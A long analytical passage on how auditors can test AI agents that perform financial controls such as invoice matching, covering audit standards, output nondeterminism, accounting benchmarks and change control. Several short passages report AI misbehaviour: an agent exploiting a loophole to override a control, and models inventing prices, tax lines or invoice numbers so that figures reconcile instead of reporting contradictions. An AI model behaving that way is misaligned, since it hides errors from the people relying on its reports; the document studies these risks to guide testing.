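If an agent does not qualify for the reduced testing that programs get, the auditor can try the rules for manual controls. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, now AS 2110, directs auditors who plan to rely on manual controls to test how consistently people apply them. This requirement suits an agent better than the rules for programs because the auditor does not assume consistency.

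The rules are difficult to apply to an agent because they are written for controls that people perform. AS 2201 requires auditors to determine whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, and a well-designed control is deficient in operation if that person lacks either. The definition of ICFR, which follows an SEC rule, describes a process that the company's board, management and "other personnel" carry out. The definition of a deficiency also refers to "management or employees" preventing or detecting misstatements.

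The word "person" in these passages can't mean that a human must perform every control, because AS 2201 also contains rules for automated controls. A literal reading would rule out even an ordinary matching program. The problem doesn't arise under ISA 330, which requires the auditor to find out "by whom or by what means" the company applied the control.

An auditor might instead treat the employee responsible for the agent as the person who performs the control. This works reasonably well for authority, because the employee can approve what the agent may do. But the accounts-payable manager's competence does not make the agent better at reading invoices. AS 2201 lets the auditor consider the combined competence of a company's staff and the outside parties who help with its financial reporting, though mostly smaller companies use such help. By analogy, an auditor could assess the agent and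 the clerks together, but the clerks see only the 3,336 flagged invoices.

It makes more sense to keep the purpose of each requirement and look for other evidence that serves it. The table lists evidence that could do this for the invoice agent.

| What the auditor considers for a clerk | What could stand in for it with an agent |
|---|---|
| Authority, from the job description and approval limits | Management's written approval of the agent's tasks, and system permissions that match it |
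| Competence, from training and experience | Results on invoices whose right answers the company fixed in advance |
| Changes in key staff | Changes to the model, prompt, tools or data sources |
| Answers to questions about the procedure | The agent's decisions on invoices that the auditor alters on purpose, and interviews with the people who set it up and supervise it |

An agent's system permissions alone don't show what management has authorized it to do. Its account may be able to release a payment of any size even though management has approved it only for invoices up to $10,000. Results on a general accounting exam are also weak evidence of the agent's competence because, like a clerk's degree, they don't show how well it reads this company's invoices.

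Walkthroughs need more adjustment, because the auditor stops at important points to question staff about what the procedures require. The PCAOB wants these questions to go beyond the transaction being traced, because they can reveal a missing control or other kinds of transaction. An auditor might ask a clerk what happens when two delivery records seem to match one invoice.

The auditor can type the same question into the agent, but the reply is generated text and may not match what the agent does with a real invoice. A better test is to give a copy of the agent an invoice with two possible delivery records and see what it does. The auditor can then change the supplier, the wording or the amount and repeat the test as often as needed, whereas a clerk would soon notice the trick invoices. The auditor should still question the people who wrote the prompt, since they know which exceptions they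 had in mind and which they have seen since. The auditor then has to compare what they intended with how the agent behaves.

Re-performance, the strongest kind of test, may not always be possible. The AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) warns that an AI tool's logic can change, so auditors may be unable to review the code or re-perform the work. In the invoice case, the agent may not reproduce its earlier decision if the auditor runs it again. But the auditor can still re-perform the check by comparing the invoice with the order and delivery record, because those documents determine the right answer. An agent that estimates how many customers will fail to pay is harder to test, because no document contains the right answer when the estimate is made.

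With these substitutes, an auditor can use the manual rules to test an agent. But those rules don't cover the risk that a single change to the agent's configuration affects every later invoice. If an agent misapplies a new instruction, the error can affect all of the work, whereas a misunderstanding by one of four clerks may affect about a quarter of it. The auditor therefore needs both the repeated testing that manual controls require and the ITGCs that automated controls depend on.

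### Three views on how to classify an agent

One view is that auditors can extend the existing categories to cover agents. KPMG considers its existing advice on controls over AI "equally applicable" to agents and agentic workflows. Its earlier *AI in finance implementation guide* (2024) covers AI tools under familiar headings such as process controls and general IT controls. AS 2201 offers some support for this view. Under that standard, auditors choose which controls to test by whether they address the risk, whatever the company calls them, and gather more evidence for controls with higher risk. An agent could then count as a high-risk automated control, which auditors would test more heavily than a conventional program.

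This lets auditors start work without waiting for new rules, but it also leaves each firm to decide how far to extend the old ones. One firm might test five invoices and another 500, and both could say they had matched the evidence to the risk. KPMG itself describes risks that a fixed matching program does not have. For example, an agent might exploit a loophole to finish its task sooner and override a control in the process.

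Others argue that agents break the assumptions on which existing controls depend. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), from a consulting firm, lists four such assumptions:

- a human is responsible for each judgement
- systems behave deterministically
- user roles can keep incompatible duties apart
- changes arrive in managed releases

An earlier paper, Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), concludes that companies need to replace controls they update only periodically with more dynamic ones. The SEC rule's reference to "personnel" gives this view some legal support, although the people who design, approve and supervise an agent could count as those personnel.

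The argument is right about the two savings. A test of one requires a system that behaves deterministically, and benchmarking requires changes that the auditor can trace. An auditor may still be able to rely on an agent, though. Clerks are not deterministic either, and auditors have always relied on controls that clerks perform, but they test more of the clerks' work. The assumption about human judgement is a more serious problem. When a clerk wrongly approves an invoice, the auditor can ask why, to find out whether the clerk misunderstood the procedure or was careless. An agent's explanation is less reliable, so the auditor may know how often the agent fails but not why.

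On the strictest view, only the fixed rules around the agent should count as the control. The agent could read each invoice and find the order and delivery record, but an ordinary program would compare the figures and decide whether to approve payment. The auditor could use a test of one for the program and benchmark it in later years. The company would know exactly which rule it was applying, and a new version of the model would not change that rule.

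But the program can compare only the figures it receives. Suppose a supplier switches from boxes of 100 bolts to boxes of 80. The company ordered 500 bolts, the invoice bills for five boxes, and the warehouse records five boxes. The agent assumes 100 bolts to a box and converts both box counts to 500 bolts. All three figures match, so the program approves the invoice, although only 400 bolts arrived. Uniqus counts an agent as part of ICFR when it produces information that a control relies on. If the program depends on the agent's conversion, the auditor still needs evidence that the agent converts correctly.

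Fixed rules are more useful where they don't depend on the agent's reading. For example, the accounting system could refuse to pay any invoice, even one the agent has approved, unless the warehouse had recorded a delivery from that supplier that no other invoice had used. If the remaining defects were overcharges of $500, the errors would be well below materiality even if the agent missed all of them. AS 2201 does not require an auditor to test a control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement. The auditor might then test the fixed rule but not the agent, as long as the overcharges are that small and other weaknesses do not add to them.

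The auditor should classify each part of the process separately. Where fixed logic makes the decision, the auditor can use a test of one and, if the conditions hold, benchmarking. Where the agent decides, the auditor should test many of its decisions across the year, as they would for a clerk, and also test the ITGCs over its configuration. This requires no new category of control, but the company must know which part makes each decision.

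### What standard setters have said about companies' AI

Standard setters have to address both auditors' and companies' use of AI, and guidance on one does not necessarily settle questions about the other. For example, the guidance on AI in audits that the UK's Financial Reporting Council published in June 2025 concerns auditors' own tools. The AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* covers both. When a company's AI produces or supports material information, the AUASB expects the auditor to understand the application and consider its inputs, process and outputs, along with the ITGCs and management's review.

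A vendor may restrict access to the logic, data or assumptions of its AI. In non-authoritative guidance, the AUASB warns that this may limit the scope of the audit if the auditor has no suitable alternative. In the United States, if the scope of an ICFR audit is restricted, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The invoice agent's auditor may have an alternative, because comparing invoices with the company's own documents does not require access to the vendor's model.

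In the United States, the PCAOB has amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, and AS 2301. Its Federal Register notice (2024) says the changes are meant to improve audit quality and protect investors. According to the SEC, they emphasise controls over information technology and specify how auditors should evaluate external information that a company gives them. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors of calendar-year companies first use them for 2026. The changes may affect how an auditor evaluates the invoices and delivery records behind an agent's decisions, but they do not change the AS 2201 rules on benchmarking or on the competence of the "person". Uniqus reports that the PCAOB's inspection priorities for 2026 include how auditors evaluate AI and automated tools at the companies they audit. Inspectors may therefore question an auditor's approach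 to an agent before any standard addresses agents.

The IAASB has gone further towards changing its standards. Its *Technology Position Statement* (2024) recognises that companies use increasingly sophisticated technology in their reporting. The board followed this with its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), which cites a Center for Audit Quality survey in which one in three audit partners said companies in their main industry were using AI in financial reporting or planning to. The board considers ISA 315 a strong foundation for identifying and assessing IT risks, but stakeholders had asked for more clarity on how auditors should respond to those risks, and the board gave this issue high priority.

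The IAASB gave medium priority to outside service providers' use of emerging technologies. Its plan for 2024 to 2027 does not include a revision of ISA 402, the standard on companies that use such providers. The IAASB also asked whether auditors must always understand the logic of their own AI tools, or whether evaluating the output is sometimes enough. That question applies equally to companies' agents.

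On 5 August 2026, the IAASB published proposals to revise ISA 330 and the standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures. The consultation runs until 15 December, according to the board's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. In *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the board concludes that standards should set out principles rather than rules for particular technologies, which makes a separate category for AI agents unlikely.

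The draft's explanatory paragraphs address the assumption behind the test of one, that automated controls operate consistently, and cover how emerging technologies might affect an auditor's view of it. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a question on whether respondents support these paragraphs. The draft also clarifies when auditors may use evidence from earlier periods.

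Another proposal would make it more important to judge an agent correctly. The ISAs now require auditors to carry out some substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure. The draft would remove that requirement and, in narrow circumstances, let auditors respond to a risk with tests of controls alone. The inherent risk could not be at the higher end of the scale, the risk could not be significant, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level.

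Routine invoice matching might qualify. If the auditor does no substantive checks, detection risk in the audit risk formula is 100%. If inherent risk is 50% and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, control risk can be no higher than 10%. In the earlier example, where the auditor still checked some invoices directly, a control risk of 25% was acceptable. An auditor who does no direct checks would therefore need much stronger evidence that the agent is reliable, and would have no other test to catch the agent's mistakes if that evidence was wrong.

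The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final standards. The board proposes that they apply to periods beginning at least 18 months after approval. On that timetable, the first calendar year under the new ISA 330 would be 2030.

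## How accurate and consistent agents are at accounting work

An auditor who tests the agent needs to know whether it gives the same answer each time it processes the same invoice, and whether that answer is correct. An agent that approved everything would be perfectly consistent and correct on 98% of invoices, but it would miss all 2,400 defective ones. An agent that flagged a given overpriced invoice on nine runs out of ten would be less consistent but far more useful.

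A test of one, in which the auditor tests a single instance of a control, depends on the agent performing that control consistently. But an agent can be consistently wrong, so whether errors reach the accounts depends on whether its work is correct. Much of the published evidence covers only consistency or only correctness.

### Where variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probabilities from which the software picks come from a score that the model gives to every possible next token:

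probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to approve or flag an overpriced invoice, and at temperature 1 the probability is 60% for "approve" and 40% for "flag". If the company lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the agent approves the invoice every time, which is consistent but wrong.

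Even at temperature zero, repeated runs can differ because the model's scores can shift slightly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The same invoice can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour and at night. This usually doesn't affect the decision, but it can when "approve" and "flag" have nearly equal scores.

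In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He identified batch size as the main reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. Many engineers had blamed rounding combined with the unpredictable timing of graphics chips. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes Horace He's reply that servers running on other kinds of chip have the same problem, because their load varies too. Horace He wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of the post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ordinary server software produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero. With the new routines, all 1,000 runs gave the same text, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

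*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, have since cut that slowdown to about 34%. A request that needs a repeatable answer can still slow down everyone who shares the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when only one of its eleven requests needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the computations instead of replacing the routines, and produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant method.

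The fix is also incomplete. *Vosti* (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another server program, and found that the scores still changed when other conditions varied, such as how the server split up a long prompt. An auditor whose client says its agent runs in a "deterministic mode" should ask which conditions the mode covers. A company that uses a vendor's hosted model may have no such mode, and can't control whose requests share its batches.

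An agent's inputs can also change between runs. If the warehouse records a delivery at 10:15, an agent that checks at 10:00 should flag the invoice and one that checks at 11:00 should approve it. To measure how much the agent itself varies, a tester has to keep the records fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, where the agent queries current data, from a controlled replay, where it queries a frozen copy. Returning the recorded query results in order is not enough, because the agent may make different queries the next time.

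The more steps a task has, the less likely an agent is to repeat all of them the same way. An agent that repeats each of ten steps with a probability of 98% repeats the whole sequence 82% of the time (0.98^10). *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that, in 1,140 runs of agents on office tasks, 60% of divergences began in the first two steps.

In one case from *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an agent ran three times on the same data problem and called the same four tools in the same order. In one run, a differently worded search found no earlier cases, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar ones. All three runs escalated the problem to a person, so the final decision did not show that the agent had seen different evidence.

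### How often agents repeat their decisions

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, November 2025) measured how often five models gave identical outputs when they repeated the same financial task. The tasks were answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing database queries and drafting client summaries. The study had 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

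| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are inherently less consistent, and recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks. Their evidence is weak because the models came from different makers, differed in much more than size, and included only one above 70 billion parameters. In Thinking Machines' test, which the study cites, a model with 235 billion parameters gave the same output all 1,000 times once the batch problem was removed.

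The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 16 identical outputs out of 16 give a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 100%. The study measured repeatability, not correctness, so a small model that misread a filing the same way every time would score 100%.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 agent runs on two invented tasks: sorting alerts about suspicious transactions and dealing with errors in financial data. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision on all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. When a trade had a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. If the control includes alerting someone, an auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed that the agent skipped this step twice.

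For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. Both companies have since released newer models. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable. On average, 94% to 95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, which includes the tools, inputs and results.

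When one run in three disagrees on a case, the case still scores 67%. Average agreement of 95% could therefore mean that about 15% of cases got mixed decisions, rather than 5%.

A fixed procedure seems to make agents more consistent. In a separate test, two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, reconciled records in cases that all required the same four tools. In every usable case, all eight runs matched exactly, including the inputs and results. The models and cases differed from those in the main test, so the fixed procedure may not be the only reason. Agreement can also be perfect when the logs are incomplete. When Khatchadourian deleted the same calls from the logs of repeated runs, the agreement scores stayed at 100%.

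Using tools in the same sequence each time may still be a useful sign that an agent is right. In Yagubyan's study, six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1. When the sequence was consistent, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it varied. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had used all the required tools. Differences in the inputs to the tools did not predict errors, but they may matter more in accounting, where a slightly different supplier name can bring up another company's orders.

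### Accuracy on accounting tasks

AI researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. (These are unrelated to the audit strategy of benchmarking.) The one closest to everyday bookkeeping is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Accountants wrote its 160 tasks, including 61 reconciliations, about ten invented companies at the end of a month. Each of nine models did every task eight times, working with spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. Another AI model graded the answers against an average of 14 yes-or-no criteria per task, and its grades matched those of human experts on 97% of a sample.

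The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56% of the criteria on average and 59% on reconciliations. It met every criterion on only 9.5% of attempts, and on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever did. Independent experts who redid 20 of the tasks from scratch did much better, agreeing with the reference answers on 273 of 276 criteria.

These scores do not represent accounting work in general. Models had scored consistently high on the original pool of 599 tasks, so Benchek and colleagues kept the companies with the hardest tasks. They also left out tasks where the right response was to ask a question or decline, a skill an invoice agent needs to pass doubtful cases to a clerk.

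In most of 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, the model found the right documents but then reasoned incorrectly. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. None of the 74 attempts failed mainly because of how the model used its tools.

In a practice task set in a law firm, someone had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense instead of in an asset account. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared the asset account with its supporting ledger, found zero in both and concluded that the books needed no adjustment, but the balances matched because the fees were missing from both. An invoice agent could make the same mistake if it assumed that two matching records were complete.

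Finding planted errors is even closer to what a control does. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents. For 480 bundles, the models had to write the accounting entries and produce a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the whole balance sheet right 46% of the time. The other 230 bundles contained a deliberate contradiction. Across 1,380 attempts, the models detected a problem in 80% and identified the right one in 72%. Results depended heavily on the type of contradiction.

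| Planted contradiction | Found and correctly named |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with its transactions | 98% |
| A payment is split across invoices in a way that cannot reconcile | 85% |
| Two incompatible transactions have the same reference | 68% |
| An invoice's subtotal, tax and total do not add up | 60% |
| The supplier's documents do not support the input tax claimed | 23% |

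An ordinary program can check an invoice's arithmetic correctly every time, so a company has little reason to use a model that might catch 60% of errors. The panel mixed older and cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest current models would probably do better, but that doesn't help an auditor whose client has chosen a cheap model for 120,000 invoices.

Correct figures can also rest on the wrong evidence. In a smaller test, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. In the invoice case, an agent could match an invoice for 100 units to a delivery of 100 units for another order, and a test of the amounts alone would not catch the error.

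A more worrying error is making figures agree when the agent should report that they conflict. Tumpati and colleagues showed three models how their balance sheets differed from their own entries and let them try again. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at reporting contradictions, by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents that they should have reported as inconsistent.

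The same tendency appears when models read receipts. According to *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), models sometimes changed the price of an item, or invented a tax line, so that the items added up to the total. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made one up. These errors are worse for a control than ordinary misreadings, because they remove the discrepancies the control is supposed to find. A company may encourage them by telling its agent to resolve differences before flagging them.

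Better models make only some of these errors less often. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) analysed why 20 agents produced wrong financial spreadsheets. Claude and GPT agents failed fewer tasks and made far fewer mistakes in building the spreadsheet. But they misread instructions and made poor professional judgements about as often as weaker agents, and these causes accounted for 85% of their wrong attempts. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. The formulas in such a spreadsheet can all work, so a reviewer has to check it against the instructions to find the mistake.

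There is less evidence from real accounting departments. Benchek and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Choi and Xie of 277 accountants, which found that AI improved the quality of the accountants' work. A survey like this does not give an error rate that an auditor could use.

### The chance of succeeding every time

A single success rate does not show whether an agent can be trusted to succeed repeatedly. Researchers therefore report two further measures. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then over k runs:

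pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one run succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8, or 0.9^8). Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. A control usually gets one attempt at each case and has to keep succeeding, so pass^k is closer to what an auditor needs. An agent with a 90% chance of reconciling a bank account correctly each month would get all twelve months right in only 28% of years.

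In *APEX-Accounting*, Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest measured pass@8, solving 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass^8, solving 2.6% on all eight. Formulas that estimate these rates from a model's average success rate can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 9.5% of its attempts. With that chance on every task, it would have solved 55% of them at least once in eight runs and practically none on all eight. It actually solved 20% at least once and 1.9% every time, because its successes were concentrated in a small group of tasks.

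The invoice agent detects 90% of defective invoices and misses 240 a year, but these figures also don't show whether its misses are random or systematic. If they are random, any defective invoice has a 10% chance of getting through, whereas if they are systematic, the agent always catches some kinds of defect and always misses others.

If the misses are random, the company can run the agent twice on each invoice and flag any invoice that either run flags. That would cut the misses from 240 to 24, but it could nearly double the false alarms, from 1,176 to about 2,340. If the misses are systematic, the second run misses the same invoices as the first, so the agent looks perfectly consistent. A dishonest supplier who discovers that the agent ignores an extra line for "handling" can then add one to every invoice. An auditor can find out whether the misses are random or systematic by running the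 agent several times on the same defective invoices and checking whether it misses the same ones each time.

### From a benchmark to one company's agent

Published results are most useful for deciding what to test. Based on them, an auditor might test the invoice agent on totals that don't add up, missing invoice numbers, deliveries that belong to another order and items absent from both records. The results also give the auditor reason to question a vendor's claim of near-perfect accuracy and to ask which tasks and model version produced the figure.

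A model's benchmark score does not show how well a company's agent will perform, even if the agent uses the same model. Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 met 12% of the criteria when limited to $1 per task and 55% when allowed $50. A company that handles 120,000 invoices will set a much lower spending limit for each one, although matching an invoice is also a much smaller job than a benchmark task. The surrounding software can also affect the score. Moving the models into a setup designed for accounting changed the average score by about one point, but raised Grok 4.5's by 7.5 points.

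The documents also differ. *FinBalance* used clean text, without the handwriting, missing pages and scanning errors of real invoices, and 32% of its bundles contained a contradiction, compared with 2% of the company's invoices. Most benchmarks also count all errors equally, but an auditor cares whether the agent missed a $500 overcharge or a $5,000 delivery that never came. *FinancialAuditBench* warns that its graders check only selected parts of each document and may miss mistakes elsewhere, so even work with a full score may contain errors.

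Even if the detection rates in *FinBalance* applied to the company's 2,400 defective invoices, they wouldn't show whether this agent could let a material error through. The agent would miss 48 of those invoices at 98% detection and 1,848 at 23%, and 600 misses could reach materiality. The auditor therefore has to test the agent on the company's own invoices.

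## Changes to the model, the prompt and the tools

Test results on the company's own invoices apply only to the version of the agent that produced them. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions in May, an auditor who tested it in March knows only how it worked until May. An agent's behaviour depends on its whole configuration, and some of the people who can change the configuration work in other departments or for other companies.

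### What counts as a change

Much of the data an agent reads changes throughout the day as warehouse staff record deliveries and buyers place orders, but these updates do not change the control. A practical rule is to treat something as a change to the control if it could alter the agent's decision on an invoice while the invoice, the order and the delivery record stay the same. A new delivery record is therefore ordinary input, but a revised purchasing policy that lets prices exceed the order by 5% is a change if the agent consults it, even though nobody has modified the agent itself.

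COSO draws the boundary about as widely, asking companies to treat models, prompts, thresholds and retrieval indexes (the searchable document stores an agent consults) as controlled parts of the system. That means restricting who can change them, documenting approval of each change, and keeping a version history and a plan for reverting changes. The table applies this to the invoice agent.

| Part | Who can change it | How a change would show |
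|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor, or the employee who selects the model | A different model name in the agent's logs, or a notice from the vendor |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The finance or IT staff who maintain it | A new entry in the prompt's version history |
| Retrieval sources | Whoever updates purchasing policies, contracts and supplier data | A different date or version on the document the agent retrieved |
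| Tools | The owners of the connected systems and their software suppliers | Release notes, or a different reply to the same test query |
| Thresholds | The agent's administrators | The settings log, or a jump in the share of invoices flagged |
| Memory | Clerks who correct the agent, and the agent when it stores a note | The list of stored notes, but rarely a change request |
| Routing between agents | The workflow's designers, or the orchestrator as it runs | A record of which agent handled each step |

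A change to one part of an agent can alter the effect of another. In COSO's example of an agent that posts reconciled items by itself, any change to the posting threshold needs approval from several people, logged evidence, sampling of results afterwards and regular monitoring of the model's behaviour. Monitoring matters because the effect of a threshold depends on the model. Suppose the old model gave doubtful matches a confidence of 80% and a new one gives them 95%. With a threshold of 90%, the agent used to hold those matches back and now posts them, although the settings log records no change.

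Some mistakes are obvious at once. In another COSO case, a wrong currency setting turned matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days. A mistake that turns exceptions into matches is harder to notice because it gives clerks less to review, so they are unlikely to complain.

Failing to update a source can also cause errors. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for consumer credit. The compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for people with high credit scores, but an agent kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new policy for its document store. The approval requirement was meant to keep bad documents out. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person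 from when a new policy arrives until someone approves it.

Tools can start returning different data without any change to the agent. If the warehouse system begins to report boxes instead of units, the agent may read 5 where it used to read 500. Improvements to a tool can also change its data. When Guda and colleagues added a case number to every tool so that auditors could trace decisions, they had to test each tool again.

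Memory and routing are the hardest parts to control because they can change while the agent works. The company can switch memory off, or hold back each stored note until the next release and test it with everything else. It can also set the order of the steps in code. If an orchestrator chooses the steps, the company can freeze only the orchestrator's instructions, and the company's tests have to cover the paths the orchestrator takes.

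### Changes the vendor makes

A company that uses a vendor's hosted model can pin it by naming an exact version in every request, so that newer versions have no effect. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to a fixed set of weights, or parameters, and updated versions get new IDs. The software around the model can still change, including the safety filters and the logic that picks each token. Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. Microsoft says that security patches do not affect the output of generally available models on Foundry, its AI model platform. The company using the model can check such statements by running the same test invoices every week, even when nobody has reported a change.

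Less exact model names are risky because the model they select can change. Google Cloud has offered "auto-updated" aliases for its Gemini models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the short name "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's agent platform but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. If an agent's settings contain only the short name, the company may change models just by moving to another cloud.

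Pinning also works only while the vendor keeps the model available. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as of December 2026.

| Provider | Notice before a model's retirement | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
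| Microsoft | Microsoft usually sets the date at launch, 18 months ahead, and sends a notice at least 60 days before | Depending on the type of deployment and its settings, Microsoft switches it to a newer model or requests fail |
| AWS | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |

Companies can get less notice of a model's retirement than they expect. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to shorten the notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later. Companies that use a model through another platform also have to follow that platform's dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, although Anthropic kept the model available until 15 June.

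Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose whether a deployment moves to a new version as soon as Microsoft makes it the default, moves only when the old version retires, or never moves and stops working at retirement. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. The setting that never upgrades is the safest for an auditor, because staff will notice if an agent stops working but may not notice if its model changes.

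Vendors also withdraw settings and services. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its new client software uses that version by default. A company that had set the temperature to zero and then updated the software would get errors until someone deleted the setting. The agent would then run in a way the company had not tested. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) treats the model and the interface as separate things to test. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts and its evaluation service. Any company that kept its prompt history or test results there had to save them elsewhere or risk losing audit evidence.

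### Testing and approving a new version

The company can use the same procedure for every change, no matter who causes it. First, the company freezes the proposed configuration, records every part and gives the whole a version number. If anyone edits the prompt after that, the company has to repeat the test.

The company then runs the new version on a known-answer set, meaning test cases whose correct answers people have fixed in advance. For the invoice agent, this might be 500 defective and 1,000 sound invoices, with frozen copies of their orders and delivery records. The share of defective invoices needs to be far higher than normal, because 1,500 ordinary invoices would contain only about 30 defective ones. The set should also include cases the agent has got wrong before and templates from new suppliers. The company should run the old version on the same set. OpenAI advises customers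 to compare the old and new models on representative requests before they switch. In COSO's example of a model that monitors expenses, the control owner and the reviewers both sign off on a side-by-side comparison before a retrained version goes live.

Management should set the pass limits before anyone sees the results, because people can easily excuse a near miss afterwards. It might require the agent to catch at least 440 of the 500 defective invoices and flag no more than 20 of the 1,000 sound ones. A version that still catches 90% of defects would fail the first limit by chance about 6% of the time, and one that catches only 85% would pass it about 3% of the time. If the test had only 50 defective invoices and a limit of 44, the 85% version would pass 36% of the time. The company also needs limits for each type of defect, because some cost far more than others.

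A good test result means little if staff have adjusted the prompt until it passes. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) recommends restricting access to test data and keeping it separate from training data. The same reasoning applies to prompts, so someone other than the prompt's author should hold back part of the test data.

In KPMG's example controls, business or IT staff test and approve each change before it goes live, and developers cannot release their own work. The approver needs the list of changes, the results for both versions and the limits. The release log should give the exact time of the switch so that the auditor can tell which version handled each invoice. This matters even more if the company first tries the new version on a tenth of its invoices, because two versions are then running at once.

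After the release, staff check a sample of the invoices that the new version approved. Counting flagged invoices is a poor substitute for this check. If the new version missed 30% of defects instead of 10%, the clerks' queue of flagged invoices would shrink from about 13 a day to about 11, which looks like normal variation.

Finally, the company needs to be able to restore an earlier version. In one COSO case, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The vendor updated the software that turned scanned pages into text, and accuracy fell. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three months. If a similar update made the invoice agent miss half of all defects, the agent would approve about 300 defective invoices in a quarter, worth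 $1.5 million if the goods never arrived. Restoring the old version would not correct those approvals, so the company would also have to recheck the invoices that the faulty version had approved.

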